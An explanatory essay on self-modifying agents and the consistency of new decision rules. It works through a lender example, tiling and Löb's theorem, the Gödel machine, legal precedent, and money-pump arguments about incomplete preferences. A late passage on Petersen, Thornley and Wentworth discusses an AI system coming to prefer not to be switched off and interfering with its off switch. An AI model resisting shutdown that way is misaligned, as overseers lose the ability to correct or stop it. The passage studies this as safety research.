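# Self-modifying agents and the consistency of newly adopted decision rules

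## Agents, rules and self-modification

A self-modifying agent can change how it makes decisions. Examples include a program that can edit its own code, a robot that can alter its own circuits, and a person who resolves to handle money differently. Work on such agents comes from decision theory, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence, and much of it concerns consistency. Unlike an agent with fixed habits, a self-modifying agent has to ask whether a new decision rule is consistent with what it has already done, with its other rules, and with what later versions of it will do.

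Most theories of rational choice leave out an agent's ability to modify itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare the agent in those theories to someone playing a video game. He acts on the game through a controller, nothing in the game can reach him, and he can treat himself as an unchanging unit. An agent that is part of its world is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it, so whatever lets it alter its surroundings may also let it alter itself. The change can also be accidental. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, describe a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer, both of which will act differently afterwards.

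### Observations, policies and rules

An *observation* is all the information available to the agent when it makes a choice, including its memory. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) adopt this convention directly in *Understanding Trust*, while Everitt and colleagues get the same effect by letting the agent choose based on its whole history. An *action* is what the agent then does, and a *policy* assigns one action to every possible observation.

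Suppose a lender can either lend or refuse when somebody asks for money. A partner is a borrower with a repayment history. A clean partner has never defaulted, and a defaulted partner has failed to repay at least once. A stranger has no history and may or may not offer security, meaning property that the lender may keep if the loan goes unpaid. There are therefore four possible observations with two possible actions at each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 policies.

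People seldom adopt a whole policy at once. They adopt something like "never lend to a stranger", which settles some cases and leaves the others alone. A *rule*, in this sense, is a partial policy: it fixes the action for some observations and is silent on the rest. Demski and colleagues treat a policy as a set of pairs, each joining an observation to an action, and on that picture a rule is simply a smaller set of such pairs. The lender has four candidate rules:

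- A: lend to every partner.
- B: lend to clean partners only.
- C: refuse every stranger.
- D: lend to strangers who offer security.

The *record* is the list of observations the agent has made and the actions it took. The lender's record has two entries, "clean partner: lent" and "defaulted partner: refused". The lender has not yet dealt with a stranger.

| Observation | Record | A | B | C | D |
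|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean partner | lent | lend | lend | silent | silent |
| Defaulted partner | refused | lend | refuse | silent | silent |
| Stranger with security | none | silent | silent | refuse | lend |
| Stranger without security | none | silent | silent | refuse | silent |

A rule leaves open every policy that contains it. Rule D fixes one of a policy's four actions, so eight of the sixteen policies contain it. Each of the other rules fixes two actions and leaves four policies open.

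The example is slightly unrealistic about memory. An agent that remembers everything never has the same observation twice, because its memory has grown. The lender's observations can recur only because the example reduces everything the lender knows to the type of borrower, with or without security.

A *commitment* is a rule that the agent has adopted and treats as settled for later choices. It differs from a pattern in the agent's record. The lender's two past choices match what rule B would have produced, but the lender may never have adopted B or even thought of it. Two lenders with identical records can hold different commitments, and a new lender with no record can hold several.

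### Choosing an act and the next policy

The simplest formal model of self-modification comes from Everitt and colleagues, who extend the standard model of an agent and its environment. In the standard model, time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which is whatever the agent sees next. The history is the list of actions and percepts so far. The policy maps the history to the next action, and nothing the agent does can change the policy.

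The new model changes one thing. Each action becomes a pair,

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\ p_{t+1}),$$

where $\check{a}_t$ is the act in the world and $p_{t+1}$ is the name of the policy that the agent will use at the next step. *Self-modification* is then any action that changes which policy the agent will follow later. If the agent names the policy it is already using, it does not modify itself. If only one policy has a name, the agent has no alternative to it, and the ordinary model comes back.

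The lender chooses (lend, keep the present policy) when a clean partner arrives and (refuse, keep the present policy) when a defaulted partner arrives. Then a stranger arrives with security to offer, and the lender chooses (refuse, switch to a policy that contains rule D). The lender refuses this stranger because it is still acting under the old policy, but it will lend to the next stranger who offers security.

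So a policy in this model includes more than a column of the table. It determines whom the lender lends to, when the lender will replace the policy, and what the new policy will be. To adopt a single rule, the lender must choose a whole new policy that contains the rule and specifies what to do in every other case.

Self-modification in the model also affects only later steps, since the policy named at one step governs the next. Demski and colleagues use a formalism without an explicit notion of time, so they have to add this restriction themselves, by considering only decision problems in which no self-modifying action can change an action already taken. However the lender changes its policy, the two entries in its record stay the same.

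Learning does not count as self-modification here. Suppose the lender trusts a partner for years, the partner defaults, and the lender refuses him from then on. The lender's behaviour changed because it observed the default, but one fixed policy, "lend to clean partners and refuse defaulted ones", covers both periods. Everitt and colleagues make the same point about Q-learning and SARSA, two standard methods by which programs learn from reward. The program's preferred action in a given situation shifts as it learns, while the policy that takes in the whole history stays the same.

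The model needs names for policies because policies cannot all serve as their own names. If they did, actions would contain policies and histories would contain actions, so there would be at least as many histories as policies. But a policy is a function from histories to actions, and with at least two actions to choose from, there are always more such functions than histories. This is a contradiction, so some policies must lack names, and the agent can never switch to those. Everitt and colleagues suggest computer programs as the natural names. This restricts the agent little in practice, since the lender can still switch to any lending procedure that somebody could write as a program. Demski and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from a fixed set of actions, marking some of them as self-modifying, and attaching to each of these a list of the observation-action pairs it forces into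 the policy.

The model is highly idealised. The agent can switch to any named policy at any step. This deliberately overestimates the agent's freedom, because if an agent with that much freedom refrains from harmful changes, a more limited one will too. The environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to its choice of policy. Borrowers, for example, react to loans and refusals but cannot see the lender's policy. The model therefore does not cover anyone who inspects the agent's policy and acts on what they find.

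Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, borrow the model and acknowledge a further limitation. The agent modifies itself through special actions and is otherwise separate from its environment. They note that for an agent that is part of its world, it is not formally clear what would count as self-modification, because no sharp boundary separates the agent from everything else. The model thus captures only one aspect of the situation that motivates it. Everitt and colleagues were still able to use it to show that a perfectly rational agent makes only harmless changes if it foresees their effects and judges them by its present goals.

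### Three checks on a new rule

The lender in this model adopts a new policy by naming it, and the model's definition does not require that policy to be a reasonable continuation of the old one. A lender that cares about consistency could examine a candidate rule in three places before adopting it.

The lender could check the rules against its record. A rule *fits the record* if it prescribes the action the lender actually took in every recorded choice it applies to. Rule B fits. Rule A does not, because it prescribes a loan to the defaulted partner whom the lender refused. Rules C and D fit trivially, because they apply only to strangers and the record contains no choices about strangers.

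The lender's commitments are the rules already in force. Rules are *exclusive* if no single policy can satisfy them all. A lender committed to C cannot add D and keep both, since it would have to refuse a stranger with security and also lend to him. It can add A, because A and C concern different people.

The remaining check concerns the agent's *successors*, which are later versions of it or new agents that it builds to act for it. In the model, the agent chooses its policy again at every step, so a lender that adopts B on Monday has to consider that its Tuesday successor may drop B. Demski and colleagues use "trust" to mean that the earlier agent, given the chance to modify the later one, does not prefer to do so. They add that such a claim is meaningful only relative to a stated set of possible modifications. A property of an agent *tiles*, like a pattern repeated across a floor, if an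 agent that has it does not want to remove it from its successors. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for people to work on the problem, describes the two parties as "predecessor" and "successor" and notes that they are usually the same agent at different times.

A rule can pass one of these checks and fail another. D, for example, fits the record but conflicts with C. The lender cannot infer from either fact whether its successor will keep lending to strangers.

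### Proof, contradiction and Löb's theorem

One way to be sure of a successor is to prove something about it. The earliest work on tiling used this approach, which relies on a few ideas from logic.

A *formal theory* consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without argument, and rules of inference for deriving further statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that a fixed mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows the rules. A *proof* is a finite list of statements in which each is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A program can therefore check a proof without relying on what its statements mean. If the axioms are "Ada is a clean partner" and "the lender lends to every clean partner", then "the lender lends to Ada" has a short proof.

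A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. A single contradiction lets a theory prove any statement. Suppose a theory proves both "the lender refused Ada" and "the lender did not refuse Ada". From the first it follows that either the lender refused Ada or the vault is empty, since an either-or statement needs only one true half. The second rules out the half about Ada, so the theory proves that the vault is empty. The same steps would also prove that the vault is full. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, a course text, therefore gives an equivalent definition in which a theory is consistent if there is at least one statement that it cannot prove.

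A closely related principle causes problems for agents that reason about themselves. In classical logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. An agent that can prove it will refuse to lend can therefore prove both "if I lend, I will go bankrupt" and "if I lend, I will be rich". How to reason sensibly about actions one will not take is a major open question, according to Demski and Garrabrant.

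*Löb's theorem* concerns theories that contain enough arithmetic to express facts about their own proofs, which is possible because statements and proofs can serve as numbers under a suitable code. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked what follows about a sentence that asserts its own provability. Martin Löb answered three years later, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, with a more general result. For any statement P:

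> If a formal theory proves "if P is provable, then P", then it already proves P.

Here "provable" means provable in that same theory, T. If T ⊢ □P → P, then T ⊢ P, where □P means "P is provable in T" and ⊢ means "proves".

Anyone who relies on a theory believes that what it proves is true, and so accepts the premise "if P is provable, then P" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, however, the theory itself can prove this only for statements it already proves. Suppose a credit office that works strictly by a manual wants to post a notice saying that any borrower the manual approves will repay. Under a restriction like Löb's, it could post the notice only for borrowers the manual has already shown will repay, for whom the notice is unnecessary.

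Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which P is an absurdity such as "0 = 1". Because the theory already disproves 0 = 1, proving "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the theory is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this also proves 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

Self-reference connects Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents. *New report* (2015), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Patrick LaVictoire's explanation of why the institute's papers cite Löb so often. He says the theorem illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world it reasons about. To rely on whatever its successor proves when both reason in the same theory, an agent needs "if P is provable, then P" for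 statements it has not yet proved itself, which are the cases Löb's theorem rules out.

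## When a new rule contradicts a past choice

Checking a rule against past choices takes far less logic than trusting a successor. It only requires comparing two lists. A rule *conflicts with the record* if it covers an observation on the record and prescribes a different action from the one the agent took. If $R$ is the record and $r$ the rule, both written as sets of observation-action pairs, they conflict when some observation $o$ appears in both with different actions:

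$$(o, a) \in R, \quad (o, b) \in r, \quad a \neq b.$$

Of the lender's four rules, only rule A conflicts with the record. It matches the record for clean partners, but one pair (defaulted partner, lend) is enough to make it inconsistent. Rule B consists of exactly the two pairs on the record.

No single policy could both contain rule A and have produced this record, so a lender that adopts A must have changed its policy. Self-modifying agents can change their policies, and a failed test does not show that the change is bad.

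### How little the test demands

Suppose the lender met the clean partner on day one and the defaulted partner on day two. On day three it adopts the rule "From day three, lend to every partner." This reverses its treatment of defaulted partners but contradicts none of its past choices, because the lender's observation includes its memory and the date. Meeting a defaulted partner on day two is therefore a different observation from meeting one on day three, and the new rule covers only the later one.

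Any rule can pass in this way. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, studies agents whose policies take the whole history as input, and remarks that "no history ever repeats". No rule about such an agent's future choices can conflict with its record. To make situations recur, Hutter groups the histories with a function that sends each of them to one of a small number of states. The lender's categories, such as "defaulted partner", are states in this sense, and the result of the test depends on them:

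| What the lender distinguishes | Does "lend to every partner" fit the record? |
|---|---|
| Partners and strangers only | No, and neither does "refuse every partner", because the record has both actions for one observation |
| Clean partners, defaulted partners and strangers | No, because of the refusal on day two |
| All of these, and the date | Yes, if the rule starts on day three |

The test doesn't determine which grouping to use. Researchers traditionally want a state to carry enough information to predict what happens next. Hutter proves that a weaker condition can be enough. If the groups are fine enough to approximately express the original solution, solving the smaller, grouped problem also approximately solves the original one. By that standard, the lender may ignore the date if lending to a defaulted partner is worth about as much on day three as on day two, but not if it bought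 insurance against defaults in between.

Judges have the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that no two cases are identical, since they differ at least in time or place. Lawyers therefore ask whether two cases are the same in all relevant respects, and they disagree about which respects are relevant.

*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes a stricter test, the *result model* of precedent, which comes from the philosopher John Horty. Under this model, a new case must have the same outcome as an old one if every difference between them leaves the new case at least as strong in favour of that outcome. Suppose the lender refused a borrower who had defaulted once and offered security, and later lends to one who has defaulted twice and offers none. The record test finds no conflict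 because the two observations differ, but under the result model the loan conflicts with the earlier refusal. To use the model, the lender must first decide which facts favour a loan and which count against one, because logic does not determine this.

A new rule can logically contradict a past choice only if the rule also covers the past. If it covers only future choices, the demand that it agree with past ones needs a separate argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on precedent reports that individuals normally feel free to decide differently the next time, unless someone has relied on what they did before, while courts and other institutions often treat their past decisions as binding.

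Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, defends a much stronger demand on individuals too. Piper builds on Edward McClennen's idea of *resolute choice*, in which a rational agent does what it has resolved to do. On Piper's version, a choice must be consistent with earlier relevant choices even if the agent never made an explicit resolution. For example, Phoebe once chose to be Timothy's friend, so she must now act as though she had promised to drive him to the hospital. Piper allows for changed circumstances and new information. Piper's requirement is a claim about what makes a preference genuine, and a lender could reject it without contradicting itself, though breaking with its past may have practical drawbacks.

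### An inconsistent self-description

Even a rule that covers the past doesn't create a contradiction on its own. If the rule is "lend to every partner, on every day", then the lender broke it on day two, as people often break rules. Courts rely on this distinction between what was done and what should have been done when they overrule an earlier decision. The new ruling normally applies to the past as well, so it implies that the earlier court decided wrongly, which is consistent with the court having made that decision.

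*Open-minded updatelessness* gives an example from decision theory in which an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. The agent then follows the policy it should have committed to at the outset, judged by what it now understands. That policy may well prescribe something the agent did not do, such as lending when it had refused.

The trouble starts when the lender uses the rule to describe its own behaviour. Suppose its theory of itself and the world contains these statements:

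1. On every day, I take the action that rule A prescribes.
2. Rule A prescribes lending to every partner.
3. On day two I refused a defaulted partner.
4. I never lend to someone and refuse him in the same choice.

Statements 1 and 2 imply that the lender lent to the defaulted partner on day two. By statement 4, it did not refuse him, which contradicts statement 3. In classical logic, the theory now proves every statement, including that lending the whole vault to the next stranger is the best plan and that it is the worst. An agent that chooses its plans by proof gets no guidance from such a theory, and it may not notice, because each proof is valid when checked line by line.

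*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a design for a self-improving program, the *Gödel machine*. One part of the program acts on the environment, and another, the searcher, looks for proofs. The program's axioms describe the hardware, its own initial code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes and takes into account the computing resources used. The searcher generates pairs of a candidate rewrite and a proof until it finds a proof that carrying out the rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

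The machine can build proofs only from axioms and valid inferences, which protects against bad reasoning but not against bad axioms. If the axioms contradicted each other, the machine could validly prove that any candidate rewrite was useful, and it would run the first rewrite for which its search found a proof.

Schmidhuber's axioms avoid the lender's mistake because they specify when each description of the machine applies. One set describes the program at step 1, and another describes how the machine's state changes from each step to the next. If the machine rewrites itself at step 500, its new code can differ from its code at step 1 without contradicting any axiom. The lender's statement 1, by contrast, applies to every day.

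Past choices are more prone to this problem than future ones. Demski and colleagues let an agent reason about the statement "I do *a*", which they note is neither a contradiction nor a tautology as long as the agent does not know its own policy. The lender can suppose that it will lend tomorrow and then suppose that it will refuse, provided it does not know too much about its own future. It cannot do the same for day two, because it remembers what it did then.

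Some ways of reasoning from past decisions still work when those decisions contradict each other. Canavotto, in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, examines a model of precedent that drops the usual assumption that past decisions are consistent, and finds that inconsistent collections of cases still behave sensibly in it. Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2024), in *When Precedents Clash*, also accept that real precedents conflict. They use the rank of the courts and the dates of the decisions to settle which precedent prevails, and work out when this gives an unambiguous answer. A lender could similarly let its most recent choice prevail. This would guide its next loan, but the claim "I always act by A" would still be false.

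### Three repairs and their costs

The lender can keep its memory of day two if it changes statement 1.

It could restrict the rule to the future, as in "From day three, I act by A." But any rule passes the record test if its starting date is late enough, so the test would no longer help a lender discipline its choices.

A starting date also leaves open which event has to come after it. Suppose a partner who defaulted on day two comes back on day four. His new request comes after the rule takes effect, but his default came before. Legislators face the same problem whenever they amend a statute. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that under the principle of *non-retroactivity*, the version that applies generally depends on when the legally relevant events occurred, so an old version can govern a dispute that arises after the amendment. Exceptions include cases where a newer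 provision fills a gap in the earlier law or better protects the parties' rights. The lender would need its own conventions about which events matter.

Alternatively, it could add an exception: "I always act by A, except towards defaulted partners." This is consistent, but it gives up the only part of A that differed from the lender's practice. A narrower exception, "except on day two", keeps that part but is ad hoc, and a lender with a long record would need a separate exception for each time it refused a partner.

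Courts add exceptions under tighter constraints, in a practice called *distinguishing*. A later court may narrow an earlier ruling by adding a condition, but it must keep the original conditions, and the narrowed ruling must still support the earlier result. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a trustee wrongfully gives away trust property, and a court rules that the recipient must return it because she paid nothing for it. A later court may let another recipient keep such a gift because he had relied on it, for example by using it as security for a loan. The narrowed ruling still supports the first result because the first recipient had not relied on the gift in that way. The requirement to support the earlier result is a form of the record test, and the requirement to keep the original conditions stops the court from substituting an unrelated ruling that also fits the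 earlier result.

The lender could also record that it followed another rule at the time: "I acted by B through day two, and I act by A from day three." This accounts for the earlier choices as well as the later ones, which a starting date alone does not, but the lender has to keep track of which rule applied when. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which deals with systems for retrieving legal texts, separates *valid time*, when a norm has legal effect, from *transaction time*, when the official system recorded it.

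Suppose the lender switches to A on day three, lends to a defaulted partner on day four, and records the switch in its ledger on day five. If it later mistakes the date of the entry for the date of the switch, it will believe it was still following B on day four. But B requires it to refuse such loans, so the lender has the same kind of contradiction again.

The entry "I acted by B" may also be false, because a record can match B even if the lender had not adopted it.

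### How many policies fit

The lender's record leaves four of its sixteen policies standing. All four contain rule B, and they differ only in how they treat strangers with and without security. A longer list of situations makes the gap much larger. With ten situations and a yes-or-no choice in each, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies. If three of the situations are on record, each with a single action, those three actions are fixed and the other seven are free, so

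$$2^{10-3} = 2^7 = 128$$

policies fit. In general, with $m$ possible actions in each of $n$ situations and $k$ of the situations on record, $m^{\,n-k}$ policies fit.

In each of the seven situations not on record, 64 of the 128 policies lend and 64 refuse, so fit alone gives the lender no guidance about any of them. Only a record of all ten situations would single out one policy, and if the date counts as part of the situation, the record can never be complete because new situations arise every day.

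The lender has even more candidates when choosing a rule, because a rule need not cover every situation. In each of the ten situations, a rule can require lending, require refusal or not apply, which makes $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules. A rule fits if it either matches the record or does not apply in each of the three recorded situations, and any of the three options is allowed in the other seven. So $2^3 \times 3^7 = 17{,}496$ rules fit, including one that never applies. To choose among them, the lender needs another standard, such as an estimate of how much each rule would earn.

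### Fitting the acts and fitting the reasons

The lender might also look to the reasons for its past choices, but it cannot recover them from the choices alone. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to infer what an agent is rewarded for from its behaviour, in the form of a *reward machine*, a diagram of a task's stages that determines which rewards are available at each stage. Even when the agent's complete policy is known, several different reward machines can make that policy optimal. A record covering all ten situations would therefore establish the lender's policy but not its reasons.

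A new rule can fit an agent's past choices but conflict with the reasons for them, or the reverse. The lender may have refused the defaulted partner to avoid a loss or to penalise a broken promise. If an insurer now offers to cover all losses on loans to partners, Rule A still conflicts with the refusal on day two, but it is compatible with the aim of avoiding losses. The dated rule "from day three, lend to every partner" fits the past choices, but it would defeat the aim of penalising broken promises.

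Horty's *reason model* of precedent makes the distinction precise. In this model, each past decision ranks the reason given for it above the considerations on the other side, and later decisions must be consistent with these rankings. Suppose the lender refused a borrower who had a steady income, a past default and untidy accounts, and gave the default as its reason. This decision ranked a default above a steady income. If the next borrower has a steady income, a past default and tidy accounts, the lender must refuse him too.

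If the lender had given the default and the untidy accounts together as its reason, it would have ranked only the combination above a steady income and would be free to lend to the next borrower. Under the result model, the lender is free to lend in both versions, because the new borrower has one fact fewer against him. Two lenders that made identical choices can therefore face different constraints if they gave different reasons. A lender that wants its new rules to fit its reasons has to write those reasons down when it acts.

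## Why past choices can limit later ones

A lender can set aside both its past choices and the reasons for them without contradicting itself, as long as it keeps its description of itself accurate. Whether it loses anything by doing so is a practical question. Economists came to this question by asking why people abandon their plans even when nothing unexpected has happened.

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, studied a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time and weights each enjoyment by how far off it is. Suppose the weights are 1 for today, 0.5 for tomorrow and 0.4 for the day after. On Monday he compares a pleasure of size 10 on Tuesday, worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him, with one of size 14 on Wednesday, worth 0.4 × 14 = 5.6, and plans to wait for the larger one. On Tuesday the same pleasures are worth 10 and 0.5 × 14 = 7, so he takes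 the smaller one. He has learned nothing new in between, and he could have predicted the change.

Strotz proved that a person who keeps re-evaluating his plans will confirm them only if the weight shrinks by the same factor with each step of delay:

$$\lambda(d) = k^{d},$$

where $d$ is the delay and $k$ is a constant. With $k = 0.8$, waiting wins on both days, by 8.96 to 8 on Monday and by 14 × 0.8 = 11.2 to 10 on Tuesday. Strotz doubted that people are born with weights of this form. He thought that most of them start out overvaluing whatever is near, and that parents and society train them out of it.

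Strotz called people who never notice the problem spendthrifts. Those who do notice can make only the plans they expect to carry out, or they can *precommit*, which means removing or penalising their later options in advance. Strotz took his university salary in twelve instalments rather than nine, although earlier payment would have earned him interest.

### Three ways of choosing over time

Piper gives numbers for a similar conflict in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*. In the morning, Irene wants to keep to her diet at dinner, but she knows that by then she will want to abandon it. She could have her dentist wire her jaw shut.

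| Outcome | Value to Irene in the morning | Value to Irene at dinner |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps to the diet | 5 | 3 |
| The dentist wires her jaw | 4 | 1 |
| She abandons the diet | 1 | 5 |

The decision tree has two choice points. In the morning Irene either goes to the dentist, which leaves her no further choice, or stays at home. If she stays at home, at dinner she either keeps to the diet or abandons it.

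Under *myopic choice*, an agent treats every choice as if it were the first. Irene stays at home in the morning because she would rather diet without wires, but at dinner she compares 3 with 5 and abandons the diet. Piper credits Strotz with introducing the idea and Peter Hammond with developing it in his 1976 paper *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice*. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson draws on Hammond to make a finer distinction between strictly myopic and *naive* agents. A strictly myopic agent considers each choice as if it were the only one it will ever make, while a naive agent picks the best complete plan without asking whether it will later depart from it. Irene would abandon the diet as either kind of agent.

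Under *sophisticated choice*, an agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, which is called *backward induction*. Irene sees that at dinner she would choose 5 over 3, so staying at home would lead to her abandoning the diet. In the morning she values that outcome at 1 and going to the dentist at 4, so she has her jaw wired.

Under McClennen's *resolute choice*, an agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start, even if it would later prefer something else. In the morning, Irene plans to stay at home and diet, which she values at 5, and at dinner she follows the plan.

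It isn't obvious which of these outcomes is a loss, because the two columns have no common scale. Strotz compared a person over time to an infinity of individuals, and thought that weighing their welfare against each other was as difficult as it is between different people. Abandoning the diet is the worst outcome by Irene's morning values and the best by her values at dinner. Wired jaws are worse than keeping to the diet by both sets of values (4 against 5, and 1 against 3). Only the sophisticated Irene suffers a loss that she would recognise at both times, and she suffers it because she can't rely on herself at dinner.

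McClennen argues that this gives Irene a reason to keep to the diet when dinner comes. Had she expected to give in, she would have gone to the dentist, so keeping to the diet still leaves her better off than she would have been. But at dinner the dentist is no longer an option, and she can get 5 by giving in. The comparison with the wires shows that she gains from being the kind of person who keeps to plans, not that keeping to this plan is her best option at dinner.

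*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) treats psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. A sophisticated plan is credible because no later self has a reason to depart from it. The paper adds that resolute choice is harder to compute, because once earlier and later selves cooperate at all, an agent can no longer solve the decision tree just by working backwards through it. McClennen's own claim was fairly narrow. In *Connections* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from his 1990 book, he presents resolute choice as a practical solution for agents who do not evaluate options by the standard expected utility method.

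### A loss made of permissible steps

Irene's trouble comes from preferences that change. An agent whose preferences stay the same can also lose if those preferences are *incomplete*, meaning that for some pair of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent, any small improvement to one option would make it prefer that option. But an agent that can't compare a career in law with a career in music usually still can't when the law salary rises by ten dollars. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield regard such gaps as ubiquitous in ordinary life, although standard theories call anyone who has them irrational.

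Suppose the lender owns a boat and can't rank it against a certain field. It also can't rank the field against the same boat with torn sails, though it prefers whole sails to torn ones. Somebody offers to swap the field for the boat, and the lender accepts. Somebody then offers to swap the boat with torn sails for the field, and the lender accepts again. Neither swap went against its preferences, but it now has a boat with torn sails when it could have kept one with whole sails.

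*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) distinguishes this from a *forcing* money pump, a series of offers in which an agent's preferences require it to accept a sure loss. The lender's preferences permitted its choices but did not require them.

The lender could protect itself by never swapping things it can't compare. The researcher John Wentworth gave an example of an agent like this, which keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and he saw nothing wrong with it. He withdrew that claim in *Why Not Subagents?*, written with David Lorell, and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse by the agent's own standards than another it could have followed.

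Refusing to swap can leave a lender worse off on average. If a coin toss lands heads, the lender may exchange one boat for three fields. If it lands tails, the lender may exchange one field for three boats. Before the toss, a lender that plans to accept whichever offer comes up has an expected gain of one boat (half of three minus half of one) and, by the same arithmetic, one field, while a lender that plans to refuse both offers gains nothing.

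### Remembering the options turned down

A less restrictive remedy is for the agent never to take an option worse than one it turned down earlier. The lender with the field remembers that it could have kept the undamaged boat, so it refuses the torn one. The rule still allows the first swap.

To follow this rule, the lender must remember which offers it refused as well as its past actions. An ordinary policy can still include such a rule, because observations include memory. A lender that inherited the field and one that swapped a boat for it have different observations, so one policy can prescribe a different action for each.

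The remedy is too strict if taken literally. Suppose the lender turned down $100 for the boat in spring. By autumn the best offer is $80, and keeping the boat in the shed is worth only $60 to the lender. Both options are worse than the $100 it turned down, so the literal rule would leave the lender with no permitted option.

Petersen's formal version, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, avoids this by using the past only to break ties. It has two steps:

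1. Find the plans that are acceptable now. Drop every available plan that is worse than another, and then any plan the agent ranks equal to one it has dropped.
2. If several plans remain, choose any that was not worse than an alternative available earlier.

In autumn the first step leaves only the $80 sale, so there is no tie to break and the lender sells. When the lender has the field and is offered the torn boat, the first step leaves both options because the lender can't compare them. The second step then removes the torn boat, because the lender could earlier have kept the whole boat, which was better. The lender therefore never has to act against its present preferences, unlike a resolute agent, which sometimes must.

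When the lender knows the whole decision tree, the second step always leaves it at least one option. If it starts on a plan that no other plan dominates, it can still reach that plan's outcome as long as it keeps following the plan.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with a dominated plan, provided its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. For naive agents, but not sophisticated ones, the result also requires that the chance of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Resolute agents avoid dominated plans simply by carrying out a plan that was undominated when they chose it.

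### Does the rule amount to a complete ranking?

Once the lender has given up the whole boat, it refuses every offer to trade its field for the torn boat. To an onlooker, this looks exactly like preferring the field. As the lender turns down more things, it must refuse more offers, and it might eventually act like an agent that ranks everything. Petersen calls this process *trammelling*.

He took up the question because of the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist being switched off. Such a system would have no preference between courses of events in which it shuts down at different times. If its choices gradually gave it such preferences, it could acquire a reason to interfere with its off switch.

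For agents that discover new parts of the tree as they go, Petersen uses a stronger rule, which forbids an agent from choosing something if it knew it could have had something better before. He shows that the agent keeps all its freedom unless the new parts contain new outcomes, and that even then any loss is limited. The agent can always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are *comparability classes*, which are groups of outcomes such that the agent can compare any two in the same group but no two from different groups. The proof assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that the tree contains no chance events.

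If the lender can rank any two boats and any two fields but never a boat against a field, the options fall into two classes. After turning down a fine boat, the lender may refuse every worse boat from then on. But if the best boat and the best field are both on offer, it can always choose freely between them.

For decision trees that the agent knows in advance, Petersen's argument is conceptual. A mule that can't compare hay with water stands five metres from each. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it preferred hay, because it picked a plan arbitrarily and is carrying it out.

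In the discussion beneath *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth replied that this "frontloads all the trammelling". Once the agent picks a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that match the plan. An AI system that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch might stop people from pressing it. Petersen answered that a choice does not reveal a ranking, since the agent might choose differently from the same options next time. He added that Thornley's proposal places further conditions on how the system acts.

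Petersen and Wentworth disagree partly about what should count as a gap in preferences. Petersen requires only that the agent was free to choose either option at the start, while Wentworth wants the gap to show in what the agent does afterwards. Petersen's limit establishes that the agent always keeps some freedom, but not that this freedom remains where a designer needs it. The coin toss makes the problem worse, because a lender that wants the average gain must fix in advance a rate for exchanging boats for fields. Wentworth and Lorell go further and argue that an agent that avoids dominated choices will, with probability 1, end up without serious gaps.

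### The case for ignoring the past

The lender that inherited its field and the one that swapped a boat for it are now each offered a torn boat. They have the same options, with the same consequences, and neither can get the whole boat by refusing the torn one. If the heir may accept, it is hard to see why the other lender may not.

The principle behind this argument is *separability*. In Gustafsson's version, whether an option is rational at a choice point does not depend on any part of the tree that the agent can no longer reach from there. Money already spent, offers refused and plans once made matter only if they affect what the agent can still get. Piper explains that such an agent treats its own earlier choices like any other outside event that limits its options. Strotz likewise held that it is not rational to follow a plan merely because it used to be the best.

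*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* overstates its case when it objects that separability amounts to assuming that the agent has no memory. A separable lender can remember that a partner defaulted and use that as evidence that he will default again, but it can't treat two choices differently when it can still get the same things in both.

The lender might reply that the outcomes differ, because owning a torn boat after giving up a whole one is more annoying than just owning a torn boat. If the lender prefers the field to that outcome, it can refuse the swap without giving its past choices any special weight.

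Gustafsson replies that if agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices can ever break a requirement of rationality. Dating every observation weakens the record test in the same way. Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as distinct only if it can be rational to care about the difference, and holds that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept the better thing.

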